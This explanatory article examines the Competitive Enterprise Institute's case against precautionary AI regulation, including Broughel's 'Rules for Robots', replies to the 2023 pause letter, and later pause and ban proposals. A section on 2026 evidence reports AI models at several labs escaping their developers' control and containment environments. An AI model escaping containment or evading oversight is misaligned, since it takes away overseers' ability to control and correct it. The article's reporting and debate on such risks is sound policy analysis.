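# The Competitive Enterprise Institute's case against precautionary AI regulation and existential risk claims

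## The institute, its writers and the ideas they start from

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) is a free-market think tank in Washington, D.C., that has campaigned against government regulation since 1984. In the past few years its writers have extended that campaign to artificial intelligence. They oppose a pause on AI research, licences for AI developers and most other rules meant to stop a harm before it happens, and they want much better evidence than they have seen so far that AI threatens humanity's survival. They would rely on markets, contracts, insurance and the courts to deal with harms that do occur. By contrast, many researchers and campaigners who take an AI catastrophe seriously want checks on the most powerful systems before anyone trains or releases them.

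### Four decades against the regulators

Fred Smith, a writer on regulation and antitrust, launched the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) on 9 March 1984 from the kitchen he shared with his wife Fran, who sat on the first board. The institute tells this story in its online history, *It All Started in the Kitchen*. Smith stayed president until 2013, according to *Fred L. Smith, Jr* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2015), a biography filed with Congress. Kent Lassman runs the institute now.

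The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) says in *Our Mission* that it aims to reform "America's unaccountable regulatory state". It publishes studies, makes its case to legislators and agency officials, and goes to court. Two of its lawyers served as co-counsel in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*, in which the Supreme Court struck down part of the structure of the board that oversees company auditors.

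CEI has campaigned on a wide range of issues. It opposed mandatory labels on milk from cows treated with a bioengineered growth hormone, defended genetically modified food, and published a book against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. In 2020 it started a campaign against rules it thought were hindering the response to COVID-19, and in 2023 it started another against the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust policy.

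CEI's AI texts repeat the reasoning it used in an early dispute over drug approval. When the AIDS activists of ACT UP protested against the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the late 1980s to demand faster approval of HIV drugs, CEI took their side. Smith saw "human freedom pitted against the bureaucratic quest for caution and neat statistics". The reasoning is that an agency that worries only about approving a bad drug will overlook the patients who die waiting for a good one.

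CEI's Center for Technology and Innovation handles its work on AI. CEI says the center's job is to keep the regulatory state out of frontier industries, and that it advances "market discipline as superior to regulatory intervention". It also wants to convince the public that innovation tends to make people safer and healthier, and that government intervention tends to do the opposite.

### Who pays for the work

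CEI takes no government grants or contracts and has no endowment, so it depends on what donors give from year to year. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's audited *Financial Statements* show revenue of $9.4 million for the year to September 2024, including $8.9 million from grants and contributions. The technology center spent about $725,000 that year, roughly 8% of CEI's total spending. CEI's revenue rose from $5.3 million in fiscal 2011 to $10.1 million in fiscal 2023, according to ProPublica's *Competitive Enterprise Institute*, a page that the non-profit newsroom compiles from tax filings.

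CEI's donors are harder to identify. CEI says that individuals, businesses and foundations who share its values fund it, and that its own policy experts direct the work independently. Neither that statement nor the accounts name any donors. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' profile *Competitive Enterprise Institute*, CEI's 2004 annual programme listed foundations as the source of 52% of revenue and corporations as the source of 31%.

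Outsiders can trace some of the institute's funding because American charities must report the grants they make on their tax returns. Grantable's *Competitive Enterprise Institute*, which gathers those returns, lists $24.2 million from 75 funders between 2021 and 2024. The largest was Donors Trust, with $7.6 million, followed by the Vanguard Charitable Endowment Program, with $5.5 million. The Sarah Scaife Foundation and the Searle Freedom Trust gave $1.9 million each. Donors Trust, Vanguard Charitable and the National Philanthropic Trust run donor-advised funds. A person or company pays money into an account and recommends where it should go, and the grant is recorded under the fund's name. These three funders gave about three-fifths of the recorded total, and the people behind that money remain anonymous.

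A company that pays CEI directly files no such return, so for technology firms the best evidence is what they publish themselves. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025) lists CEI among the groups that receive the "most substantial contributions" from its American public policy team. Amazon's *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* (2025) lists CEI among the organisations to which its policy office paid $10,000 or more that year. Meta lists CEI among the outside groups it worked with in 2025 and says it sometimes supports such groups' events, but it doesn't say whether it paid CEI. The tax returns also show a little trade-association money, such as $15,000 from the Consumer Technology Association in 2024.

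These connections are several years old at least. Root, Friedman and Tabuchi (2019), in *Following the Money That Undermines Climate Science*, found the Charles Koch Institute and a fuel-industry lobby among the sponsors of a CEI gala. The programme, which CEI confirmed as genuine to *The New York Times*, also listed Google and Amazon, embarrassing two companies that had pledged support for the Paris climate agreement. In Mother Jones' *Google Has Made Some Generous Contributions to Climate Change Deniers* (2019), a Google spokesperson says the company sponsors groups across the political spectrum that favour "strong technology policies" and strongly disagrees with some of them on climate. People close to the company told the reporters that it also wanted to influence conservative lawmakers and help pay for a deregulatory agenda. ExxonMobil's support for CEI began earlier, with gifts of at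 least $2.1 million from 1997 until the company reportedly stopped in 2006, according to DeSmog's *Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI)*, a profile by a site critical of climate sceptics.

At least two large technology companies give CEI money. Neither CEI nor Google discloses how much Google gives, Amazon discloses only a minimum, and none of the three says whether any of the money paid for work on AI. CEI's accounts show that, as of September 2024, the unspent gifts that donors had restricted to a purpose were for work on asset forfeiture, the Federal Trade Commission and the Environmental Protection Agency. But most gifts are unrestricted, so CEI can spend them on AI or anything else. Being on a corporate list doesn't prove agreement either, since Google's also includes the American Civil Liberties Union and the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

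### The people who write about AI

James Broughel wrote *Rules for Robots* (2023), the longest early statement of the Competitive Enterprise Institute's (CEI) case. Jessica Melugin directs the Center for Technology and Innovation and works on antitrust, online speech and AI. Alex Reinauer, a research fellow there, works on similar subjects. Clyde Wayne Crews holds the Fred Smith fellowship in regulatory studies. He has studied the cost and reach of federal rules at CEI for many years and published a report on AI in 2026.

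CEI's main AI publications from these years include:

- **2023:** *Rules for Robots*, in which Broughel sets out a four-step test for proposed AI rules and applies it to several industries.
- **By March 2026:** *The AI Revolution: Who Will Write the Future?*, a video that asks Congress to consider a temporary moratorium on state AI regulation.
- **2026:** *Don't Panic: A Skeptic's Guide to the AI Jobs Doomsday*, a study whose starting point is that past fears of technology destroying livelihoods usually proved misplaced.
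- **Featured in autumn 2026:** *Welcome to the Machine*, a study of the move toward superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability.

CEI publishes these people as individual authors, and they differ in emphasis. The center's own statement describes regulation as something that tends to make life worse. Broughel expects it to be necessary in some cases, where existing law falls short and markets fail badly. According to CEI's announcement of his report, *‘Rules for Robots’ report offers framework for AI regulation*, he would then prefer performance-based rules, which set the result a firm must reach and let the firm decide how to reach it. He also criticises the six-month pause on AI research that an open letter called for in 2023, mostly because it lacked specifics. In the video, quoted in CEI's *Who Will Write the Future?*, Melugin talks about the chance of "unprecedented prosperity".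 *Welcome to the Machine* starts from the premise that superintelligence will bring serious risks, including the misuse of AI in biology and a loss of alignment, where a system's goals no longer match what people want from it. It is safer to credit an argument to the person who made it than to "CEI", except where the institute speaks in its own name, as it does in the video.

### The terms they argue in

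Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of tasks. Broughel defines it similarly, but he calls the usual definitions loose and points out that the one lawmakers choose could determine how much activity an AI law covers. A pocket calculator beats everybody at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while an AGI would be able to do a firm's accounts, contracts and laboratory work well.

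An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent ruin of civilisation. Recovery would be impossible because nobody unaffected would be left to help rebuild. In the AI version that Broughel describes, a system surpasses human intelligence and acts on its own in ways that conflict with human interests. His report lists this last of twelve kinds of AI risk, after others such as data security, privacy, bias and lost jobs.

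The precautionary principle is the rule that a government should restrict an activity that may cause serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. A lifeguard follows the same rule when she clears the water because a swimmer thinks he saw a fin. Under permissionless innovation, by contrast, people may build and sell new technology without prior approval, and society deals with the harms as they appear. For example, someone can open an online shop tonight without first asking a government agency.

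In practice, the field a technology enters often determines which rule applies to it. Broughel adopts a distinction between technologies "born free", in fields that were previously unregulated, and those "born captive", in fields that already have regulators. A chatbot that suggests recipes is born free, while a program that looks for tumours in X-rays is born captive because medicine was already regulated.

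Economists usually justify regulation by pointing to a market failure, a case in which voluntary exchange leaves people worse off than they could be. For example, a dye works and its customers may both be happy with the price of cloth while the dye pollutes the water of a village downstream that has no part in the sale. Broughel defines market failure slightly differently, as needs that businesses could meet at an acceptable price but don't, typically because people lack information or can't organise to act together. A buyer who can't tell a sound used car from a wreck, for instance, may not buy one at all. Broughel adds that regulation is very often the root cause of such failures. His example is occupational licensing, which keeps willing workers out of a trade and so leaves customers unserved.

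The last basic idea is common-law liability, which courts developed case by case and which requires people to compensate those they wrongfully harm. If a shopkeeper mops the floor without putting out a sign and a customer slips and breaks a wrist, the shopkeeper has to pay, but no inspector has to approve the floor beforehand.

Suppose first that the law requires the maker of a new electric heater to send its design and test results to an agency and get approval before selling it. If the heater has a fault that starts fires and the agency catches it, those fires are prevented. If the heater is sound, people spend the winter with their old heaters, which may be worse, and the delay costs the maker money.

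Now suppose the law offers only compensation after harm. The maker sells the heater from the first day, and the fault sets fire to somebody's kitchen. The owner sues and, after showing that the heater caused the fire and that the law holds the maker responsible, collects from the maker or its insurer. The money can't undo the fire, but the judgment can lead firms to add a safety switch to later models, because rivals hear of it and insurers charge more to cover heaters without one. Liability therefore also prevents harm, but through the expectation of having to pay.

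Many products are subject to both systems. An American drug company needs FDA approval before it sells a medicine, and patients injured by the medicine can often still sue. The AI equivalent of FDA approval is preclearance, a requirement that the government approve a model before a developer trains or releases it.

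## The demand for evidence and the answer to the pause letter

The best-known call to halt AI development is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. OpenAI had released its model GPT-4 about a week earlier. The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs couldn't arrange a pause quickly.

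More than 27,000 people had signed the letter by early May, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent AI researchers, as well as Steve Wozniak of Apple and Elon Musk. The signatories worried that labs were racing to build systems that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent auditors to oversee. They wrote that they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", and they asked labs to make their existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret.

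### The burden of proof

Broughel answered the letter later that year in *Rules for Robots*, his report for the Competitive Enterprise Institute. Most of the report is about how to judge any AI rule, and the letter comes up near the end as one proposal among many. Laid out as premises, his argument runs like this:

1. A presumption of liberty and a reliance on markets have worked well for the internet and other new technologies, so the burden of proof lies with people who want preemptive rules.
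2. They meet that burden by taking a proposal through four steps: show that a problem exists, define the outcome they want, list the alternatives, and rank them.
3. People who want rules against existential risk haven't got past showing that a problem exists, because they offer speculation where they need evidence.
4. Until they do, policymakers should not adopt those rules.

Broughel takes the four steps from an executive order that Bill Clinton signed in 1993 and from the White House budget office's 2003 guidance on assessing regulations, and he wants Congress to follow them too. The most demanding step is showing that a problem exists. A regulator has to identify a failure of the market or of government, prove that it is real and either severe or systemic, explain what causes it, and find evidence for that explanation. Someone who believes that AI-generated falsehoods harmed an election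 has to show that they did, and a few hand-picked examples aren't enough.

For self-driving cars, one of his examples, he lists nine options for improving safety, including doing nothing, voluntary testing guidelines, a national database of incidents, and mandatory tests before deployment. A regulator who considers only the mandatory tests has skipped the step of considering alternatives. To rank the options, the regulator can compare costs and benefits in dollars, calculate the cost per injury avoided, or compare the risks a rule removes with those it creates.

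Nobody can show that human extinction is "systemic" by counting cases, as an analyst can with car crashes, because it can happen only once. Broughel partly recognizes this difficulty. He writes that to treat a risk as existential, someone has to demonstrate that widespread and irreversible harm could occur and is relatively likely under certain conditions. A well-supported account of how the harm would happen could meet that standard before anyone got hurt. But elsewhere he asks advocates to demonstrate the problem "empirically", which sounds more like asking for harm that has already happened. He never says which standard he means, and much of the disagreement with safety advocates depends on it.

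His colleague Melugin (2023) seems to hold the stricter view. In *We need to avoid a ‘ready, fire, aim!’ approach to AI regulation*, she wants proof of "actual market failure" before any regulation. "Doomsday predictions are no substitute for proof of actual problems," she writes. She argues that regulators can't foresee problems, so only trial and error in the marketplace can reveal which ones are real.

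### Broughel's charges against the letter

Broughel concludes that the letter doesn't prove there is a substantial problem. He writes that the signatories assume more processing power means more risk, and that there is little evidence for this. He calls the pause a misguided attempt to apply the precautionary principle. He also doubts how seriously the signatories took their own request, since Musk signed the letter and then launched an AI company.

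The charge about computing power is partly fair. The signatories set their limit by capability, at GPT-4, rather than by computing power. But they also quoted OpenAI's remark that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to slow the growth in computing power used for new models, and added, "We agree. That point is now." They feared larger models because they thought new abilities appeared in them unpredictably. The Future of Life Institute backed the general claim of profound risk with a footnote citing a dozen books and papers, but the letter doesn't measure how risk grows with computing power, which is a real gap by Broughel's standard of evidence.

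He is less fair about the letter's scope. He describes it as asking for "a 6-month pause on AI research", when it covered only the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 and asked for more research on safety. A lab could have kept studying, improving and selling its existing models. This matters to his own method, because six months without a bigger model has much smaller downsides than six months without AI research, and he can't rank the pause against its alternatives if he gets those downsides wrong. His complaint that the proposal lacked specifics is stronger. The signatories gave a length and a threshold, but didn't explain how to tell whether a half-trained model was more powerful than GPT-4, or what would happen if six months passed without any protocols.

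On the precautionary principle, Broughel argues that restricting a technology carries dangers too. His example is golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, which regulation delayed by up to ten years, by some estimates. He accepts, however, that precaution makes sense when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, such as the harm from software that would probably make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. The people who signed the letter think advanced AI meets those conditions. Whether they misapplied the principle therefore depends on how likely the harm is, which he doesn't estimate.

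The point about Musk is weak. It may reflect on him, but it has no bearing on whether the other signatories were right. His behavior isn't clearly inconsistent either, since someone can want every lab to stop without wanting to be the only one that does, and the letter called for all the key developers to pause together.

### Pascal's mugging

Cost-benefit analysis multiplies the size of a loss by its probability, and the loss from extinction can be large enough to outweigh everything else. In a world of eight billion people, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone comes to eight expected deaths, which is a small loss compared with the cost of a large regulatory programme. But if the loss also includes all the people who would otherwise have lived in the future, the total has no obvious limit, and almost any probability seems to justify almost any expense. The best-known version of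 this problem is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2009 article *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a mugger with no weapon persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a large enough reward.

Broughel thinks people use extinction this way to shut down policy debate. He recommends looking past the multiplication and asking for evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. He expects this demand to take away the argument's force in most cases. Where it doesn't, he allows that there "may be legitimate reasons to devote significant resources" to reducing the risk.

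Safety advocates mostly object that their probabilities aren't tiny. At 5%, the expected deaths among the same eight billion people are 400 million, which is serious even without counting future generations. Many AI researchers give estimates close to 5%. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues and received 2,778 responses in late 2023, a response rate of about 15%. The median estimate for the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The survey's forecast was a 50% chance that a system would outperform humans at every task by 2047, which The Week's *The god in the machine* also reports.

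Some people who build these systems share the worry. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* reports that hundreds of prominent people signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised another statement, on superintelligence. CBS News reported that Russell defended it by saying the technology, "according to its developers, has a significant chance to cause human extinction".

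None of these numbers is a measurement. Most of the people whom Grace and colleagues contacted didn't reply, those who did may have been more interested in the subject than the rest, and skill at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects. A sceptic can reasonably think 5% is much too high, but needs to give reasons for a lower probability. The Pascal's mugging objection applies to probabilities too small to tell from zero, not to 5%. That leaves Broughel's demand for evidence, which again raises the question of whether informed judgement can be evidence when there can be no cases to count.

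### Waiting for early signs

Broughel concedes more than his tone suggests. He writes that existential risks deserve careful evaluation and should get priority "when the danger is shown to be of sufficient magnitude", and that radical measures such as bans or strict licensing can sometimes make sense for them. For AI in general, he prefers to wait and deal with risks as they emerge. He admits that waiting might fail for existential risks, but adds that "presumably there will be early signs of problems" before any catastrophe. He expects it to become clearer which risks are credible as AGI gets nearer. Melugin similarly assumes that people will have learned more about safeguards by the time existential threats become an immediate concern.

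That "presumably" matters because waiting is safe only if warning signs appear while there is still time to act, people recognise them, and somebody can respond. Broughel gives no argument for any of this. It may well be true, since most technologies fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, but without it his approach would not be tolerable for a risk that allows no second attempt.

In March 2023, before *Rules for Robots* came out, the blogger Scott Alexander criticised a related argument by the economist Tyler Cowen, who had said that nobody could foresee where AI would lead and that society should press ahead anyway. Alexander called this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", in which a person who has no idea what will happen concludes that things will be fine. He pointed out that the choice of comparison can produce almost any answer. Comparing AI with major inventions since farming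 is reassuring because none of them has wiped out humanity, but comparing it with the more intelligent human species that appeared in prehistory is worrying because their predecessors died out.

Broughel doesn't commit this fallacy outright, because he never treats ignorance about AI's risks as evidence that AI is safe. But he gives development the benefit of the doubt, which in practice leads to the same decision for as long as the doubt lasts, and a lab can train a dangerous model during that time as easily as a harmless one. He could answer that one side has to get the benefit of the doubt, and that delay also kills people, as it did with golden rice. That answer is fair if wrongly delaying AI and wrongly allowing it are about equally bad, but much weaker if one of those mistakes is permanent.

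Waiting for evidence also creates a timing problem. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, argues that governments need years to build the capacity to regulate. An agency needs a legal mandate, staff who understand the systems, and tests it trusts. If this work starts only when the warning signs arrive, the signs have to come years before the danger. On the first anniversary of its letter, the Future of Life Institute (2024) made a similar complaint more bluntly about AI companies that experiment until their systems are manifestly dangerous and only then consider a pause. It wrote that the time to brake "is not when the front wheels are already over a cliff edge".

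### The evidence by December 2026

In 2023 Broughel wrote that concrete evidence of existential risk from AI was scarce and that AGI was "still some way off from being a reality". "Some way off" is no longer a good description, though AI's results are still too uneven to meet Broughel's definition of AGI. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and it got the right final answer on 49. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% on monitoring training runs to 25% on writing the code that serves models to users.

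The evidence about control has also changed. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders to AI executives, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed in the summer of 2026 that models had escaped their control. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that, after a further lapse, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

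These events appear to be clear "early signs of problems." The existential scenario in *Rules for Robots* involves a system that acts independently and against human interests, and several companies have now seen such behavior on a small scale. The disclosures also partly meet the first of the four steps, because they came from more than one developer, which makes them more than a single anecdote, and some of the harm fell on outsiders.

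A sceptic would say that a model escaping a badly built test environment shows that the environment was badly built, not that the model could threaten a country, let alone a species. OpenAI described the model in the first incident as an internal research prototype that it never meant to release, according to Fortune (2026), and it deactivated the model and restricted access to it. The September pause also fits Broughel's view that firms have strong incentives to fix problems they create, because no law forced OpenAI to stop. The sceptic seems right about the likelihood of extinction, since nobody can derive a probability from these incidents. But the incidents undercut the idea that loss of control is only a story, and they happened at companies that were trying to prevent it.

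They also expose a gap in the plan to wait. Broughel never says which signs would be enough, or what should follow when they come. Even a written threshold may leave a company and its critics disagreeing about whether it has been passed, and an undefined one is unlikely to do better. OpenAI's safety policy defines a "critical" level of risk at which the company has promised to halt development until its safeguards are stronger. Several outside experts told Fortune that the summer incident may have crossed that level, and as of late July OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had.

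CEI's 2026 work on AI risk focuses instead on the politics and motives behind the warnings. *Welcome to the Machine* (Crews, 2026) opens by quoting OpenAI's warning that superintelligence will bring serious risks, in order to dispute the policies that OpenAI bases on it. Crews argues that many players gain from a sense of crisis, and that alarm can make commercial sense for the dominant firms. "The greatest AI threat isn't technological, it's political," he says in the *CEI Report*, which announced the paper. He published the paper in June, before the summer's disclosures. A company's motive is a reason to check its warnings, but it can't explain away an incident that embarrassed the company that reported it.

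### Later proposals for a pause

By 2026 some of the pressure for a pause came from inside the industry. In June Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that society and alignment research could keep up. It wanted governments and labs to have this option later and was not asking for an immediate stop. Anthropic was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) rejects the claim that this will end in an autonomous, all-powerful system, and notes that Anthropic itself calls the process "not inevitable".

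Sanders went further in August, citing the containment failures in a letter that asked the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause. In *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) objected that the senator had conflated separate problems and chosen the wrong remedy. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that on 23 September Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence.

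According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, that someone could easily modify to do so, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of that definition is much closer to what most people call AGI than to a system far beyond human ability.

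Critics objected to the bill's reach. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman wrote that the bill contained some of the most radical interventions ever proposed in American legislation. Broughel borrows Thierer's distinction between technologies "born free" and "born captive". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argued that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

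The pause proposed in the 2023 letter applied only to systems more powerful than the best model then available. A ban that may cover products people use every day would sacrifice much more, so it needs a correspondingly stronger case against the alternatives. Its sponsors have evidence that the 2023 signatories lacked, but the incidents they cite support tighter containment and outside inspection at least as directly as they support a ban. The bill's pause does at least address the timing problem, because the government would build its regulator while development was stopped. But the pause has no fixed end, so a slow start at the new agency would prolong it.

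## Prevention or resilience

Extinction fits badly into the four steps that Broughel wants regulators to follow, because nobody agrees on how to value it. For this case, in *Rules for Robots*, his report for the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), he borrows a framework from *The Costs of Kyoto*, a book CEI published in 1997 about the climate treaty that governments were then negotiating. In the last chapter, CEI's president, Fred Smith, asked whether humans were warming the planet, whether the warming would do much harm, and whether a treaty could stop it. Broughel asks much the same about AGI.

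### Three questions and eight scenarios

Broughel argues that a government should answer three questions before it chooses between two kinds of insurance, prevention and resilience. The scientific question is whether anyone can build AGI, and when. The economic question is whether the risk would be existential, moderate or benign. The political question is whether policy can bring about the outcome people want at a reasonable cost. A prevention strategy addresses the risk from the top down, with bans, licences or other regulation, while a resilience strategy addresses it from the bottom up, through markets, wealth and adaptation.

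Smith used storms to explain resilience in his 1997 *Testimony before the Subcommittee on Energy and Environment, House Committee on Science*. When a hurricane approaches Florida, people hear the warnings, drive away and can afford to rebuild. A similar storm in Bangladesh kills far more people because residents lack cars, communications and money. Smith concluded that governments should help people grow richer and freer to adapt, since that protects them against plagues and earthquakes as well as storms. Melugin applies the idea to AI, arguing that healthier and wealthier societies adapt better to new problems and that AI will make society wealthier.

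Broughel combines the possible answers into eight scenarios:

| Can anyone build AGI? | How grave is the risk? | Can policy achieve the desired outcome? | Best strategy, according to Broughel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not applicable | Not applicable | Resilience |
| Yes | Existential | No | Resilience |
| Yes | Existential | Yes, at high cost | Prevention or resilience |
| Yes | Existential | Yes, at low cost | Prevention or resilience |
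| Yes | Moderate | No | Resilience |
| Yes | Moderate | Yes, at high cost | Prevention or resilience |
| Yes | Moderate | Yes, at low cost | Prevention or resilience |
| Yes | Benign | Already achieved, at no cost | Resilience |

Resilience wins four of the eight, and prevention wins none outright. Broughel concludes that "the resilience approach should be the default". He doesn't rule out prevention, and writes that the best answer will depend on the problem.

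### Counting the rows

Resilience wins in four rows of the table. In the first and last rows, people need no protection because AGI is either impossible or harmless. In the other two, Broughel stipulates that prevention can't work. These rows show only that prevention is a bad choice when it is unnecessary or impossible, which hardly anyone disputes. Every row in which AGI is dangerous and policy could reduce the danger reads "prevention or resilience".

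Broughel uses that phrase to mean that either strategy might do better, depending on the circumstances, so the table would be the same even if prevention were far better in all four contested rows. The inference would be sound if the phrase instead meant that the two did equally well, because resilience would then never do worse than prevention and would sometimes do better.

Counting rows also ignores how likely each one is and how much is at stake. A homeowner can imagine many years in which the house doesn't burn down and only one in which it does, and still buy fire insurance. The score is also arbitrary. If Broughel had combined the two rows where policy can't work, resilience would have won three rows out of seven.

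Smith was more careful about this. He proposed estimating the probability and cost of two mistakes, ignoring a true warning and acting on a false one, and picking the strategy with the lower expected cost. He then called it "highly likely" that humans weren't significantly affecting the climate. He was wrong, but he did give the probability judgement that his method needs. Broughel repeats the warning about two kinds of mistake without saying how probable he thinks any of his rows is. One row, that AGI is scientifically impossible, has become hard to believe since he wrote because of the research that AI systems did in 2026.

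The strangest row combines an existential risk with a policy that would achieve the desired outcome at low cost. The case for prevention should be strongest there, but Broughel leaves the row open because preventive measures can backfire. A ban that backfires hasn't achieved the desired outcome at low cost, so it belongs in a different row. He could reply that resilience might also achieve the outcome at low cost. That is plausible for storms, since a rich country recovers from them, but he doesn't explain how markets and wealth would protect people from a system that had already escaped human control. They would have to help beforehand, for instance by paying for better defences, and somebody would have to decide to build those.

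### Careful developers and dangerous rivals

In his June 2023 Forbes column, *How Regulating AI Could Empower Bad Actors*, Broughel explains how a ban might backfire. He argues that companies like Microsoft and Google have the expertise to develop AI safely and reputations to lose if they don't, so holding them back would leave the technology to somebody worse. He worries about China, an authoritarian state known for surveillance, and as much or more about malicious people inside the United States, who may already be running AI projects in secret. In *Rules for Robots* he adds North Korea, terrorists and hackers who steal advanced systems. In another column, *Why Corporate Regulation Cannot Safeguard Against AI Existential Risks*, he complains that people preoccupied with "Terminator scenarios" neglect the more pressing threat from bad actors.

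Melugin states the international half of the argument more bluntly, saying that adversarial countries won't observe any limits America sets for itself. People outside free-market think tanks share this worry. Bove (2023), in *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research*, reported that Gates opposed a pause for the same reason.

Some invented numbers help to show what the argument has to establish. Let p0 be the chance of a catastrophe without a rule, and p1 the chance with it, before rivals take advantage. Let q be the risk that less careful rivals add because the rule has held the others back. L is the loss in a catastrophe, and C is the cost of the rule in the same units. The rule pays if:

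(p0 − p1 − q) × L > C

Suppose p0 is 2%, p1 is 1%, L is 1,000 and C is 5. If rivals add 0.3 percentage points of risk, the rule saves an expected 7, more than it costs. If they add 0.6 points, it saves only 4, less than it costs. The rule breaks even at 0.5 points.

The larger the loss, the less the rule's cost matters. If L is 100,000, the rule is still worthwhile when rivals add 0.99 points. But once they add more than a full point, the rule increases the total risk, and a larger loss makes the rule even worse. The argument about rivals is therefore a better objection to a pause than the argument about cost. It works even for someone who thinks preventing extinction is worth almost any sacrifice, and it doesn't depend on dismissing such people as victims of a Pascal's mugging.

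The answer then depends on q, which Broughel doesn't estimate. He writes only that governments must weigh the two risks against each other. Some of his examples suggest that q is low. Hackers can only steal advanced AI that somebody has built, so a pause at the leading labs would leave them less to steal. The labs' rivals would also struggle to run secret projects if training a powerful model takes a great deal of computing power that is hard to hide. In Davidson's *Watch for 'bad actors' in AI power struggle, regulators urged*, an AI expert draws the opposite conclusion from Broughel's and wants regulators to stop bad actors by watching anyone who uses vast amounts of computing power.

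Broughel's enthusiasm for open-source AI also conflicts with his argument. He opposes licensing partly because it would hinder developers who publish their models for anyone to use, but terrorists and North Korea can use those models too. The careful developers have also been less reassuring than he expected, since the containment failures of 2026 happened at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. That raises p0, the risk of doing nothing.

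It is harder to judge whether China would join a pause. Stuart Russell, who signed the pause letter, pointed out that China had already introduced rules for generative AI while America and Britain had "no red lines whatsoever", according to Fortune (2023). He also told the World Economic Forum that some people read rules China announced after the letter as a ban on large language models, because the rules required the systems to output true information. Russell wasn't answering CEI, but his examples undercut the idea that China would never restrain its AI companies. They don't show that it would join a pause, because a government can control what chatbots tell the public and still train the most powerful models it can.

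Safety advocates usually answer that verified international limits would lower q. The 2023 letter asked for a verifiable pause that included all the key developers, so Broughel's objection is much stronger against a pause by America alone. He is sceptical of an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He writes in his report for the Competitive Enterprise Institute that the agency's record is mixed, as Iran and North Korea show, and that its lessons may not carry over to AI. Both points are reasonable, but a mixed record can still be good enough. In the example, an agency that cut q from 0.6 to 0.4 points would make the rule worthwhile, even though most of the added risk would remain.

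The climate treaty gives some evidence that countries comply better than Smith expected. He thought its members would behave like those of OPEC, the oil producers' group, who kept agreeing to limit output and then pumping more. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, found that only nine of the 36 countries that took full part emitted more than they had promised, and those nine complied by using the treaty's flexibility mechanisms, such as buying credits from others. Still, the United States never ratified the treaty, and Canada withdrew. A climate treaty can do some good without two large emitters, but one absent country with a strong AI industry might be enough to defeat a pause.

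### The quarrel with precaution

CEI attacked the precautionary principle long before it wrote about AI. Gregory Conko's *Throwing Precaution to the Wind* (2000) makes the case more fully than Broughel does. Conko, who then directed CEI's work on food safety, applied the institute's old reasoning about drug approval to new technology in general. He argued that if regulators had followed the principle with polio vaccines and antibiotics, they might have spared some patients serious side effects but let millions of people die from infection.

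He also complained that, as law, the principle sets no standard of evidence and no point at which a regulator must stop asking for more tests, so in practice it means whatever the regulator wants. In February 2000, four German ministers invoked it to call for a moratorium on a genetically engineered maize, one day before its expected approval. The government's scientific advisers had recommended approving the crop and saw no scientific basis for the decision.

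Conko mentioned golden rice when it was new, and Broughel later made it his main example of precaution doing harm. Broughel's figure of up to ten years' delay comes from a 2019 book by Ed Regis and is the top of the range. Regulation wasn't the only obstacle. The first version of the rice contained little beta-carotene, and scientists didn't report a much richer one until 2005. The example still supports Broughel's basic point that children can go blind or die while officials wait for more certainty.

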